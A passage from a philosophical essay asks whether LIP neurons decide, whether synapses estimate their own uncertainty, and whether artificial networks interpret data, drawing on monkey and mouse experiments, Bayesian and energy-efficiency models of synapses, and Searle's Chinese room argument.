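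Something also has to set the limits, and where they should be depends on what the decision-maker wants. Suppose v and s are 1 and each correct answer earns a drink. Limits at 0.5 give 73 per cent correct answers in a mean time of 0.23, and limits at 1 give 88 per cent in 0.76. If there are two units of time between trials, the decision-maker gets about 33 drinks per 100 units of time with the closer limits and about 32 with the wider ones. If there are ten units between trials, the figures are about 7 and 8, so the wider limits are better. Bogacz and colleagues prove that there is always a best compromise between speed and accuracy.

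The monkey gets the drinks, and an LIP cell neither gains from a quick answer nor loses by a wrong one. Modellers typically assume that the decision-maker has set the limits before the evidence arrives, and Gold and Shadlen admit that we know little about how the brain sets them or what happens when the total reaches a limit. So the model describes how something with a policy reaches an answer, without specifying what has the policy.

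The policy may be in the brain too, perhaps in the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex that respond to reward. LIP together with the basal ganglia would be a better candidate than LIP alone. But the candidate would also need the areas that respond to the dots and those that move the eyes. A system that included everything needed to see, want and act would be very like the whole monkey.

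Commitment raises a separate difficulty. In a comment on one of Figdor's posts, Tony Wagstaff objected that a decision-making process can't cause a voluntary act, because a person can always choose not to act on the result. Figdor replied that if deciding to act required a further decision about whether to act on it, the decisions would never end. Her reply works, but Wagstaff's observation is a useful reminder that people can change their minds, giving up one commitment for another. When LIP firing rises and then falls back, we need a reason to say that the cells have given up a commitment, and the obvious one is that the monkey has changed its mind.

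Neurons could track a decision, affect it or make it. In a trial, a reporter's notes track the proceedings, but destroying them wouldn't change the verdict. A witness can change the verdict, but only the jury reaches it. Recordings show that LIP firing tracks the decision, but experimenters have to interfere with the firing to find out whether it affects the decision.

### Stimulating and silencing LIP

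Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, passed small electrical currents through clusters of LIP cells while monkeys watched the dots. The monkeys then more often chose the target that those cells respond to. Gold and Shadlen compare this with stimulating area MT, a visual area whose cells respond to motion. Current in MT had a large effect, as if the experimenters had added motion to the display, while current in LIP had a smaller effect, as if they had started the running total at a higher value. We should expect this difference if MT supplies the evidence and LIP adds it up.

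Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tried the opposite intervention. They first measured how well they could predict a monkey's choices from the firing of single cells when the display was identical each time. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, LIP cells averaged 0.70 and MT cells 0.54. They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences nerve cells, into one area or the other in two monkeys, and used nearby electrodes to confirm that the cells had stopped firing.

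In six sessions with MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion fell by 68.5 per cent. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, it fell by 3.7 per cent, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.16), and the monkeys showed no new preference for either side. Silencing the cells that best predicted the choice seemed to make no measurable difference to it. Silencing LIP did affect another task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets for a reward. They chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area about 9 per cent less often.

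This result counts against the claim that LIP cells decide which way the dots are moving. It also shows that being necessary for a decision isn't enough to count as making it. The monkeys could barely do the task without MT, but few people would say that MT decides, since its role is more like that of a witness who gives the jury most of its evidence.

Katz and colleagues suggest that the activity in LIP may be feedback from other areas or a product of long training. Pisupati, Chartarifsky and Churchland (2016) ask whether that activity is a "leader or follower" in the subtitle of *Decision Activity in Parietal Cortex*. Gold and Shadlen had already written in 2007 that the running total might come from elsewhere and be "merely reflected in LIP".

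Researchers can separate these possibilities by recording and silencing neurons in the same brain area. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) does this in MT and in V4, another visual area. It measures how well local electrical signals predict a monkey's choice before and after silencing the area's spikes. If a signal still predicts the choice after the local cells have stopped firing, the link between them can't depend on those cells' firing.

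### When the effect fades

Another explanation of the 2016 result is that other parts of the brain quickly took over. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues tested this in four monkeys in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022). Two monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. The experimenters mapped the relevant part of LIP in one hemisphere and silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as earlier studies had, using muscimol in three monkeys and a genetic method in the fourth.

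In the first 100 trials after silencing, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced cells less often, even when it was the right answer. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they got about 60 per cent of trials right when the answer was on that side, compared with 80 to 100 per cent when it was on the other. The bias usually faded over a few hundred trials and had almost gone by trial 500, although the cells were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. At the end of a session, the experimenters offered two of the monkeys a treat on each side, and both still strongly preferred the one on the unaffected side, so their recovery was limited to the task.

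Half of Katz and colleagues' sessions were longer than about 400 trials, so an effect limited to the first one or two hundred would have been diluted in their averages. But they looked for changes within and between sessions and found no sign of compensation. They also put both targets on the same side, to make it harder for the other hemisphere to help, and performance still didn't clearly change. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that Katz and colleagues silenced too few of the relevant cells, and that their more conspicuous moving patterns may have discouraged the monkeys from adding up evidence over time. Katz and colleagues also tried the usual dots, but in only two sessions. The amount of tissue silenced seems the more likely explanation, though neither group has shown this directly.

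The later study also leaves some doubt about what LIP does. Silencing it mainly biased the monkeys against one side and had no consistent effect on how well they told the stimuli apart. Jeurissen and colleagues answer that the LIP in the other hemisphere was intact and represents the evidence for both options, so they would expect a bias. This is reasonable, but we would also expect a bias if LIP only made the monkey readier to look to one side.

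Katz and colleagues had put a target in the part of the visual field that the silenced cells served, and suggested putting the moving pattern there. *Posterior parietal cortex plays a causal role in perceptual and categorical decisions* (Zhou and Freedman, 2019) compared the two arrangements. Silencing the cells impaired the monkeys' decisions more when the pattern was in the affected region. The decisions returned to normal once the drug wore off, according to Neuroscience News' *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions*. The difference between the arrangements suggests that LIP has more to do with assessing what the monkey sees than the 2016 result implied, though Jeurissen and colleagues describe the biases in the 2019 study as small.

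How the monkey answers may also matter. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* concludes that LIP's role in monkeys' choices depends largely on whether they choose with their eyes or their hands. It cites an earlier study in which silencing LIP biased choices made with the eyes but not those made with the hand. But a monkey that sees dots moving left judges the same thing whether it answers with its eyes or its hand. If different cells are involved in the two cases, it is easier to say that the monkey made the judgement than that either group of cells did.

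Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity". A committee can still reach decisions after losing a member who influenced them while she was there. So a null result doesn't prove that LIP is irrelevant. They add that an injury to one area may disrupt another area that performs the task. A positive result therefore wouldn't prove that the decision happens in LIP.

### Adding up and stopping

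Other experiments suggest that different brain structures play different roles in a decision. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) reports that silencing one side of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to direct the eyes, made monkeys take longer to answer, especially when the motion was weak. With the weakest motion, the added delay was about five times as long as in a simple eye movement, so slower eye movements alone can't explain it. In the drift-diffusion model, moving the limits further apart also slows answers most when the motion is weak.

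However, another group silenced the same structure and found a bias without signs of a higher limit. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* speculates that those monkeys may not have been stopping at a limit at all. If the 2023 result holds, LIP may help to build up the total while the colliculus helps to end the process. Deliberation and commitment, which Gold and Shadlen's definition joins, would then depend partly on different cells.

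*Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (2026) describes recordings from 3,566 LIP neurons in two monkeys that watched moving dots and made two separate reports. Each monkey first looked at a neutral blue target to show that it had finished watching, and only later looked at one of two red targets to show which way the dots had moved. LIP contained separate but coordinated representations. The work of deciding may therefore be divided within LIP as well as between LIP and other structures.

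Even the claim that LIP adds up evidence is open to question. *A conflict between spatial selection and evidence accumulation in area LIP* (2022) reports that when monkeys had to judge motion under time pressure, the LIP signal that picked out a target became weaker as the evidence improved and the monkeys became more accurate. The paper concludes that selecting a place to look and accumulating evidence can occur separately and can even conflict. Perhaps LIP does different things in different tasks, or perhaps the usual task makes two processes look like one because the monkey always looks in the direction that it judges the dots to be moving.

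Huk, Katz and Yates (2017), in *The Role of the Lateral Intraparietal Area*, observe that recordings from LIP have shaped ideas about deciding, and that these ideas have in turn shaped how researchers interpret the recordings. There is nothing wrong with this, but the phrase "decision-related activity" may therefore reflect the theory as well as the data.

### Ramps and steps

The rising line in the graphs is an average over many trials, and an average can have a shape that none of the trials had. Suppose a cell's firing rate jumps from 30 to 70 spikes per second on each of ten trials, after 100 milliseconds on one trial, 200 on another, and so on up to 1,000. The average then rises by 4 spikes per second every 100 milliseconds, which looks like slow accumulation even though nothing accumulated on any trial.

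Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, found that a sudden step fitted most of the individual LIP neurons they studied better than a gradual ramp. Shadlen and several other researchers disputed the analysis in a comment published the following year. The question is hard to settle one cell at a time because a single cell fires too irregularly to reveal its underlying rate from moment to moment. Cells also differ, and the activity of some resembles a ramp only after averaging.

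More recently, experimenters have recorded from hundreds of neurons at once, so they can average over cells on a single trial instead of over trials. They report that the resulting signal drifts and wanders during individual decisions much as x does in the model. This is good evidence that something in LIP accumulates, at least in the standard task. It doesn't show that every cell ramps, since the average activity of a population can climb gradually while the activity of some cells jumps.

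This dispute matters less to whether the neurons decide than it first appears. People sometimes decide suddenly, so jumping wouldn't rule out deciding, and a jump might be a better model of commitment than a ramp is. If the cells only jumped, though, that might weaken the comparison with deliberation, because they could be registering a result that the monkey had reached by other means. A ramp wouldn't prove that the cells decide, because a bathtub also fills gradually and overflows at a fixed level without deciding anything.

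### Choice signals all over the brain

In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory published *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, which reports recordings by twelve laboratories from more than 600,000 neurons in 279 brain areas of 139 mice. Each mouse saw a pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. Signals about the pattern appeared briefly in the visual areas. Ramp-like activity followed in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain, which also carried information about the mouse's choice. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere.

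These recordings show which cells' activity correlates with the choice, not which cells produce it. Some of the activity probably has more to do with moving than with choosing, since a mouse about to turn a wheel is also tensing its muscles and shifting its posture. Monkeys watching dots and mice turning wheels may also rely on different brain structures. But the map makes it less likely that researchers will find one small group of cells where the choice is made. Katz and colleagues had already suspected that decision-related activity is spread broadly across the brain, and they noted that rats, too, can perform an evidence-accumulation task without their parietal cortex.

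If the signals are that widespread, the brain is a better candidate for the decider than LIP is. This helps those who identify a person or animal with its brain. For everyone else, it weakens the case for distinguishing the brain from the animal as the decider, because the more of the brain takes part, the less reason there is to single out one part.

### What the results can change

Someone who holds the whole-animal view can accept all these findings, since each can be stated with the animal as the decider. The data may still change what we say about the animal's organs. For example, LIP could turn out to be an organ for choosing where to look rather than for deciding in general.

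The literal view is more vulnerable, because Katz and colleagues' result is evidence that LIP cells don't decide in the task they studied. A defender could say that LIP is one contributor among many and that a larger network decides. The brain-wide recordings are compatible with this, but they don't favour it over the simpler description that the mouse decides using that network. Smortchkova reports that Figdor considers it justified to extend a model when it succeeds in the new domain and changing the terms would be disruptive. Here the change would cause almost no disruption, since the researchers already use expressions such as "represents the accumulated evidence".

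These results fit Dennett's approach well. A theorist who began by calling LIP a "decider" could now replace that label with several more exact ones, for cells that supply evidence, cells that add it up and cells that help to stop the process. The experiments support dividing the work this way, but not his further claim that each part sort of decides.

On the technical view, a decision is just the total of the evidence reaching a limit, so whether neurons decide depends on the disputed facts. Recording from neurons and silencing them can show whether there is a total, where it is, whether it has limits, and which cells respond when it reaches one. If the ramps had turned out to be artifacts of averaging, that would have shown "LIP decides" to be false in this sense, without any philosophical analysis of the word "decides".

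The part-for-whole reading doesn't extend to "LIP decided", because silencing LIP can leave the monkey's decision almost unchanged.

On the observer-relative view, the ten-line program decides only for someone who reads its output as an answer. The monkey's case looks different because the firing can lead to an eye movement, and the eye movement to a drink, whether or not a scientist is watching. That doesn't settle whether the firing also stands for the motion of the dots without an observer's help, and silencing the cells can't settle it either.

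Even if experimenters found a small circuit with every property they have looked for, Hacker and Figdor could still disagree about whether it decides. The circuit's firing would add up the evidence on every trial, silencing the circuit would make the monkey permanently unable to choose, and stimulating it would produce whichever choice the experimenters wanted. Hacker would say that the circuit enables the monkey to decide, while Figdor could say that the circuit itself decides. Both could predict the next experiment equally well, because everything the circuit does can be described without the verb "decide".

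## Do synapses estimate?

Estimating seems to require less than deciding. It needs no options or commitment, so a synapse might estimate something even if no group of cells in LIP decides anything. In *Synaptic plasticity as Bayesian inference*, Aitchison, Jegminat and colleagues (2021) propose that synapses estimate how strong they ought to be. They also propose that a synapse keeps error bars on this estimate, meaning that some state of the synapse reflects how far off the estimate is likely to be.

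When a spike reaches a synapse, it slightly changes the voltage of the receiving cell. Neuroscientists call this change a postsynaptic potential, or PSP, and in the model its size is the synapse's weight. The model assumes that each synapse also has a target weight, the weight that would serve the animal best given the weights elsewhere in the network. *Probabilistic Synapses* (Aitchison, Pouget and Latham, 2014), an earlier version of the proposal, gives the example of a golfer, whose target weights in the motor cortex might be those that contribute to the best possible swing. The targets drift because the golfer gets stronger and other synapses are also learning.

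In the simplest version of the model, the cell receives a feedback signal equal to the difference between its target voltage and its actual voltage, plus noise. Aitchison and colleagues assume this signal and leave its source open. Under the delta rule, a standard learning rule, every synapse that was active changes by the same amount, the feedback multiplied by a fixed learning rate.

Aitchison and colleagues replace the delta rule with two hypotheses. The first, Bayesian plasticity, is that a synapse's uncertainty sets its learning rate, so the same feedback changes a synapse more when its uncertainty is high. It is named after Bayes' rule, which is used to revise probabilities given new evidence. The second, synaptic sampling, concerns the PSPs at a single synapse, which differ in size from one spike to the next. The hypothesis is that they differ more when the synapse's uncertainty is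 greater. Either hypothesis could be true without the other.

### One update in numbers

A simplified version of the rule shows how uncertainty can set the learning rate. Suppose that a synapse could observe its target weight directly, though with some noise. Its best estimate would then change like this:

new mean = old mean + k × (observation − old mean)

k = synapse's variance / (synapse's variance + observation variance)

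Suppose the old mean is 1.0, the observation is 1.6 and the observation variance is 0.12. If the synapse's variance is 0.04, k is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.12) = 0.25, and the mean moves to 1.15. If the synapse's variance is 0.12, k is 0.5, and the same observation moves the mean to 1.30. The observation also reduces the synapse's variance, to 0.03 in the first case and 0.06 in the second.

Real synapses would have to learn from feedback about the whole cell, so the paper's approximate rule is more complicated:

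Δμ = (σ²/σ_δ²) x f − (μ − μ_prior)/τ

Δσ² = −(σ⁴/σ_δ²) x² − 2(σ² − σ²_prior)/τ

Here μ and σ² are the synapse's mean and variance, x is 1 if a spike has just arrived and 0 if not, f is the feedback, and σ_δ² is the variance of the feedback. The ratio σ²/σ_δ² corresponds to k. The terms containing the time constant τ pull the mean and variance back towards fixed starting values, because old information about a drifting target goes out of date. Each spike reduces the variance, which then grows again when the sending cell is silent.

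In simulations, the synapse's 95 per cent interval contained the target weight 95.4 to 96.8 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of feedback. The Bayesian rule also made smaller errors than the classical rules, even when those used the best possible fixed learning rate. In a recurrent network (one whose units feed back into each other), the Bayesian rule's mean squared error was about a tenth of theirs. Error bars would clearly be useful to an animal, which is a reason to look for them in synapses but doesn't show that synapses have them.

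### What the mouse data show

Nobody can measure a synapse's uncertainty directly, so Aitchison and colleagues use the sending cell's firing rate as a substitute, since a synapse gets information about its target only when that cell fires. If both hypotheses are true, the variance of the PSP divided by its mean should be inversely proportional to the square root of the firing rate, so a synapse whose sending cell fires four times as often should have half the normalised variability.

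They tested this prediction on existing data from mouse visual cortex. The original experimenters had estimated the firing rates of neurons in living animals and then measured PSPs between pairs of the same neurons in vitro. The theory predicts a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. The 136 data points gave a slope of −0.62, which differed significantly from 0 (P < 0.003) but not from −0.5 (P = 0.57).

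Those two P values imply that the data were compatible with any predicted slope between roughly −0.2 and −1.0, which means many other theories could have passed the same test. The test also didn't measure learning, so it only indirectly supports the claim that uncertainty sets the learning rate, through the assumption that PSP variability reflects uncertainty.

Aitchison and colleagues respond to one alternative explanation, that PSPs become less variable at higher firing rates because synapses release neurotransmitter more reliably, which would have nothing to do with uncertainty. In the layers of mouse cortex that supplied the data, release usually becomes less likely at higher rates, which would make PSPs more variable.

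### Synapses that only save energy

Malkin, O'Donnell and colleagues, including Aitchison himself, offer a more serious alternative in *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses* (*eLife*, 2024). They consider synapses that only balance reliability against the energy it requires.

A sending cell stores its neurotransmitter in small packets called vesicles. When a spike arrives, each of the n vesicles that are ready has a probability p of releasing its contents, and each release adds q to the PSP. The mean and variance of the PSP are then:

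μ = npq

σ² = np(1 − p)q²

With 10 vesicles, p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.16. If the cell instead uses 40 vesicles a quarter the size, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation falls to about 0.08. Their total volume is also unchanged, but they need about 59 per cent more membrane, which the cell must make and maintain. Malkin and colleagues also derive the extra work that reliability requires in pumping out calcium, building the filaments that support the vesicles, and moving vesicles into place.

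They then trained an artificial network to recognise handwritten digits. Each weight varied randomly around a mean, and training adjusted both the mean and the amount of variation. Training minimised the sum of the network's errors and two penalties, one for large weights and one for reliability (low variation). Although this sum contains no term for uncertainty, the trained network had the two properties that the Bayesian account predicts. Connections whose inputs were more active tended to vary less, and connections that varied more had higher learning rates.

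Both accounts lead to similar patterns because some weights matter more than others. Let H measure how sharply errors increase as a weight moves away from its best value. Where H is large, noise increases errors a lot, so reliability is worth the resources it takes. A large H also means the feedback carries a lot of information about the best value, so a Bayesian synapse there would have little uncertainty.

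The patterns aren't identical. Suppose H is 16 times as large at one synapse as at another. If the synapses started with little information about their targets, the Bayesian standard deviation at the first would be a quarter of that at the second. Now suppose the synapses minimise Hσ²/2 + c/σ^ρ, where the first term is the harm done by noise and the second is the energy needed for reliability. The standard deviation at the first synapse would then be half of that at the second if ρ is 2, the value for moving vesicles, and about a third if ρ is 0.5, the value for pumping calcium. Malkin and colleagues likewise found that noise varies less between synapses on the energy account than on the Bayesian one.

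This difference is hard to use as a test. In *eLife*'s published reviews of *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses*, one reviewer called the two models' predictions "nearly indistinguishable". Reviewers also objected that with four possible values of ρ, one would probably match any data. The authors replied that the measured slopes are too imprecise for a comparison, and that the slopes in their deeper networks depend on training details that could also matter in brains.

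The correlation between firing rate and variability in the mouse data is −0.26, so firing rate accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. In another set of measurements, synapses with more variable PSPs changed more when experimenters induced learning, with a correlation of 0.52. A reviewer called the first result weak evidence and the second moderate. The authors replied that many unmeasured factors affect a synapse, so even a correct theory should produce low correlations. That is a fair defence of both theories, but it also means that the correlations give us little help in choosing between them.

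One of the two shared predictions doesn't come from saving energy alone. A reviewer noticed that variable connections had high learning rates only because of the training method, which reduces a connection's learning rate when its recent error signals have been large. The authors agreed that this was a separate assumption, and defended it by arguing that almost all modern training works this way. Aitchison and colleagues had already pointed out that such methods can be derived from Bayesian principles, so part of the energy account's success may come from its Bayesian rival. But an engineer can use the method without thinking about uncertainty, and evolution could likewise have produced something similar.

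### Uncertainty or stiffness?

Malkin and colleagues conclude that the brain, by being energy-efficient, may either carry out Bayesian inference or merely appear to. The question is how these two possibilities differ.

Even a synapse that follows the delta rule estimates its target weight in the statistician's sense, and so does an energy-efficient synapse that learns. The Bayesian account differs by adding a second estimate, of how wrong the first is likely to be.

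Aitchison and colleagues acknowledge that synapses would have to store this variance, "or, equivalently, the learning rate". Neuroscientists know that activity can alter a synapse's learning rate without altering its strength, so storing a second quantity seems possible, although nobody has shown how a synapse would do it. But if the variance and the learning rate are equivalent, one could describe the same synapse without mentioning uncertainty, and say only that frequent use makes it harder to change.

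The case is clearer for a computer program. *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* describes a learning rule for artificial networks that closely matches the rule for synapses. The program's designers meant one of its numbers to be a variance, and they can check whether it behaves like one. Nobody designed a synapse, so we can show that its state is more than stiffness only by finding out what changes that state and what it affects.

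Colombo and Seriès, in *Bayes in the Brain* (2012), ask the same question about perception. They discuss an experiment by Ernst and Banks in which people judged which of two ridges was taller by sight, by touch or by both. If judgements by sight have a variance of 1 and judgements by touch have a variance of 4, the best combination has a variance of 1/(1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8. The subjects' judgements came close to the corresponding prediction. Colombo and Seriès accept that people perform as if they were combining probabilities, but deny that this shows how the senses work, because a system could produce similar answers by other means, such as a look-up table. They recommend treating the Bayesian models of their time as tools for predicting and organising data rather than as descriptions of a mechanism.

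A model of synapses has an advantage over a model of ridge judgements because it makes predictions about the mechanism's parts. Colombo and Seriès say that we could learn that the brain is a Bayesian machine if Bayesian models made secure and informative predictions about neural mechanisms as well as about performance. The mouse data were meant to test such a prediction. Malkin and colleagues' result shows that this standard is too low if a mechanism without error bars predicts the same data. *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science* (2023) also distinguishes models of inputs and outputs from models of mechanisms, and argues that one can treat either kind as a description or as a mere tool. So one can use a model that mentions synapses without being committed to the view that synapses carry out inference.

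Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018) argue in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind* that the Bayesian approach is no simpler, no more unifying and no more rational than its alternatives. If they are right, we can't break the tie on such general grounds either.

### The reaching finger

An estimate is easier to define when a person makes one. *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (Körding and Wolpert, 2004) describes an experiment in which ten people reached for a target with a finger they couldn't see. A cursor represented the finger, but the experimenters shifted it to the right by a different amount on each reach, with an average of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway through the reach, the cursor usually appeared for a tenth of a second, sometimes clearly and sometimes as a blurred cloud.

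On trials when the cursor didn't appear, the subjects pointed 0.97 cm to the left of the target, so they had learned the average shift. When it appeared, they corrected for something between the average and the shift they had just seen, and relied more on the average when the cursor was blurred. This weighting has the same form as the worked update for a synapse. From the subjects' errors, Körding and Wolpert inferred that their visual uncertainty had a standard deviation of 0.36 cm for the clear cursor and 0.8 cm for the most blurred. Someone who seemed to see a shift of 2 cm should therefore have corrected for about 1.66 cm with the clear cursor and 1.28 cm with the most blurred.

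Körding and Wolpert also considered an as-if explanation, on which subjects might have learned by trial and error how far to correct for each cursor position, without representing either the average shift or their own uncertainty. To test this, the experimenters showed the final position of the cursor only on trials with a clear cursor. Subjects who had learned only a set of corrections would have had to apply the same ones to the blurred cursor. The actual subjects corrected differently when the cursor was blurred, so this version of the as-if explanation failed.

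However, Duffy, Igan and colleagues (2021), in *On Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, reanalysed the data trial by trial and disagreed. They found that subjects responded less, not more, to the smaller, clearer cursor, and that recent trials influenced subjects more than would be expected if they had learned the true distribution. They attribute the original result to averaging, which can mislead here as it can with the ramps in LIP.

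If Duffy and colleagues are right, the subjects weren't ideal Bayesians, but they still estimated the shift. Someone who guesses the number of sweets in a jar from the last jar she saw is still estimating, though badly. Whether a system is Bayesian is therefore a separate question from whether it estimates.

Körding and Wolpert measured the finger's sideways position and treated it as the "subjects' estimate of the lateral shift". In their summary, they say that the subjects represent the distribution of shifts and their own uncertainty. They recorded no neurons, so their evidence is about the subjects. Their further claim about the central nervous system is either an inference from that evidence or, on the part-for-whole reading, another way of talking about the subjects.

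The people in the experiment were trying to reach the target, and on the clear trials they could see when they had missed. Their reaches could succeed or fail, so a defender of the whole-animal view could accept where they put their fingers as behaviour that shows an estimate of the shift, even though all of them said afterwards that they hadn't noticed it. The closest equivalent in a synapse is the PSP. On the sampling hypothesis, its average size shows the estimate and its variability shows the uncertainty, but nothing suggests that the synapse is trying to get anything right.

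The synapse may also be the wrong part of the brain to credit with the estimate. *Synaptic and nonsynaptic plasticity approximating probabilistic inference* lists proposals that place Bayesian inference in single neurons, in populations and in synapses, and describes the right level as an open issue. *Network Plasticity as Bayesian Inference* (Kappel, Habenschuss and colleagues, 2015) suggests that networks of cortical neurons infer by sampling network-wide configurations. Even on Aitchison and colleagues' account, the feedback comes from outside the synapse, and the right weight depends on the weights of other cells.

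### Separating the accounts

Malkin and colleagues say that we need to find out whether later brain areas exploit or ignore the information that PSP variability carries about uncertainty. *Synaptic sampling* (2015) explains how they could exploit it. Variable PSPs make the activity of the receiving cells more variable, and later circuits could use this variation as a measure of uncertainty about the task. Aitchison and colleagues write that synapses "communicate their uncertainty", but that is accurate only if something in the brain uses the variability in this way.

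To test whether an animal's brain uses the variability of its PSPs as a sign of uncertainty, an experimenter could make the PSPs at some synapses more variable without changing their average size, then let the animal choose between answering a question and taking a small but certain reward. Noisier synapses cause more mistakes, though, and the animal may take the certain reward more often just because it is making more mistakes. The experimenter would therefore need a comparison in which weaker PSPs reduced accuracy by the same amount. If the animal were more cautious with more variable PSPs than with weaker ones, even in the first few trials, that would be good evidence that its brain uses the variability in this way.

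Körding and Wolpert's blurred cursor suggests an experiment on synapses. Suppose an experimenter made the feedback to a cell less reliable without changing how often its inputs fired or how much its errors harmed the animal. On the Bayesian account, each spike would reduce the variance by less, so the synapses should settle at a higher variance and produce more variable PSPs. On the simplest version of the energy account they shouldn't, because reliable PSPs would be as useful as before and take as much energy to produce. The experiment would be difficult because it requires controlling a feedback signal that neuroscientists don't yet fully understand.

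If both experiments supported the Bayesian account, it would be hard to argue that synapses only behave as if they estimated their own errors. The synapse's state would follow the likely error even when importance and energy use stayed the same, and the rest of the brain would respond to that state accordingly. We would still have to explain what makes a synapse's state represent anything, but "the synapse estimates its target weight and its own uncertainty" would be a substantive and well-supported claim in a technical sense.

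Figdor could argue that synapses would then literally estimate, since the same weighted average would describe both a synapse and a person reaching for a target. But the map on a phone can also use that weighted average to combine an earlier position with a new signal. It draws a wider circle around the result when the signal is poor, and the owner uses the circle to allow for the error. People say that the phone is estimating its position, but they don't mean that it is trying to find out where it is.

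An estimate in the everyday sense is an attempt at a value, and success in these experiments wouldn't show that a synapse attempts anything. The target weight is the best weight for the animal, and the animal suffers if the weight is wrong. However, we can't attribute the estimate to the animal either. When someone says that a golfer's brain estimates the distance to the hole, we can take this to mean that the golfer estimates it. But she has never tried to estimate the best strength for a synapse in her motor cortex, so if anything estimates that strength, it does so only in the technical sense.

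## Does an artificial network interpret its data?

People choose the labels for an artificial network, and it is hard to say whether those labels mean anything apart from the people who chose them. With a synapse, the difficulty is knowing what its state stands for, since nobody designed it.

Imagine a cat flap with a camera and a lock. Its software contains a unit that receives two numbers about whatever is at the door. The first, 1, measures how pointed its ears are, and the second, 0.5, measures the length of its snout. The weights are 0.8 and −0.4. The unit also adds a fixed number called a bias, here −0.3:

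sum = (1 × 0.8) + (0.5 × −0.4) − 0.3 = 0.3

An activation function then turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

output = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)) = 0.574

If the designer has set the cut-off at 0.5, the program labels the animal "cat" and the flap opens. If the cut-off is 0.6, the same animal gets no label and stays outside.

The right cut-off depends on how bad each mistake is for the household. Suppose the output is an accurate probability, and letting in a fox is one and a half times as bad as shutting out the cat. The best cut-off is then 1.5/(1.5 + 1) = 0.6. Opening the flap for this animal has an expected loss of 0.426 × 1.5 = 0.64, while keeping it shut has an expected loss of 0.57. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best cut-off is 0.5.

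The unit just multiplies and adds, and it would do the same if the numbers described a loan applicant's income and debts and the label were "approve". The designer interprets the output as the probability of a cat and weighs letting foxes in against leaving cats out in the cold. The owner also interprets it when he sees "cat" on his phone and stops worrying. But the flap opens even when nobody is looking at a phone, and it opens more often for cats than for foxes however anyone describes it.

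### The case that people supply the meaning

Searle believes brains can literally think, but he denies that running a program is ever enough for thinking. In 1980 he imagined himself in a room with piles of Chinese symbols, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English for choosing which symbols to hand back in response to others. To the people outside, one pile is a story, another is a set of questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are answers. The answers become as good as a native speaker's, but Searle still understands no Chinese.

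Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, sets out Searle's argument from this story: programs are purely formal, minds have content, and formal rules for handling symbols aren't sufficient for content, so a program isn't a mind. This applies to artificial networks too, because someone in the room could calculate 0.574 from the inputs and weights without learning that anybody had a cat.

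Critics reply that Searle is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. His thought experiment doesn't rule this out, because a whole can do what its parts can't, as an aeroplane flies although its engines don't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His answer is stronger if we ask what the symbols are connected to. In one of Bishop's examples, the man in the room is given a story about Jack and Jill fetching water. The rules connect the symbol for water with other symbols, but nothing in the room connects it with water. This objection doesn't depend on how things seem to the man, and it suggests that a reply would have to explain how symbols could be connected with the things they stand for.

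Bishop also argues that we choose which computation a physical thing carries out. Alan Turing described a machine whose arm moves between three positions on a dial, and he could have numbered those positions differently. Following Hilary Putnam, Bishop adds that a mileage counter could replace the machine. If its readings 0, 1 and 2 stand for the three positions, 3 for the first position again, and so on, the counter goes through the same sequence. Bishop uses this to argue against machine consciousness, but it may also seem to show that a network's output has no meaning of its own.

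The comparison with a counter works only for a single run whose inputs we already know. Bishop accepts that a counter can't easily match a machine that responds to inputs, because the number of possible sequences soon becomes enormous. A cat flap, for example, has to open for a cat and stay shut for a fox, but a counter would show the same reading whichever animal came.

He argues more directly from thermostats. We describe a thermostat as perceiving the temperature, but he calls this "as-if perception" because it depends on human perception and people designed thermostats for that purpose. A similar worry came up about synapses, that their estimation is merely as-if.

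In his abstract, Bishop also invokes Gilbert Ryle's idea of a category mistake. Ryle's example was a visitor who has seen Oxford's colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. Bishop claims that computation can't understand anything, so teaching programs about causes won't cure their errors. His main arguments differ from Bennett and Hacker's charge of nonsense, though his claim sounds like it. He uses a thought experiment to argue that programs don't understand, which would be unnecessary if it made no sense to say that they do.

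Researchers slightly altered the surface of a 3D-printed toy turtle, and an image classifier labelled it a rifle from every viewpoint they tested. A person would still see a turtle. This is good evidence that the network relied on patterns that usually accompany rifles but can occur without them. However, the output is a mistake only if the label "rifle" refers to rifles. On the observer-relative view, it does so because people read it that way. Anyone who rejects this view has to explain what else could make the label refer to rifles.

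### What training might add

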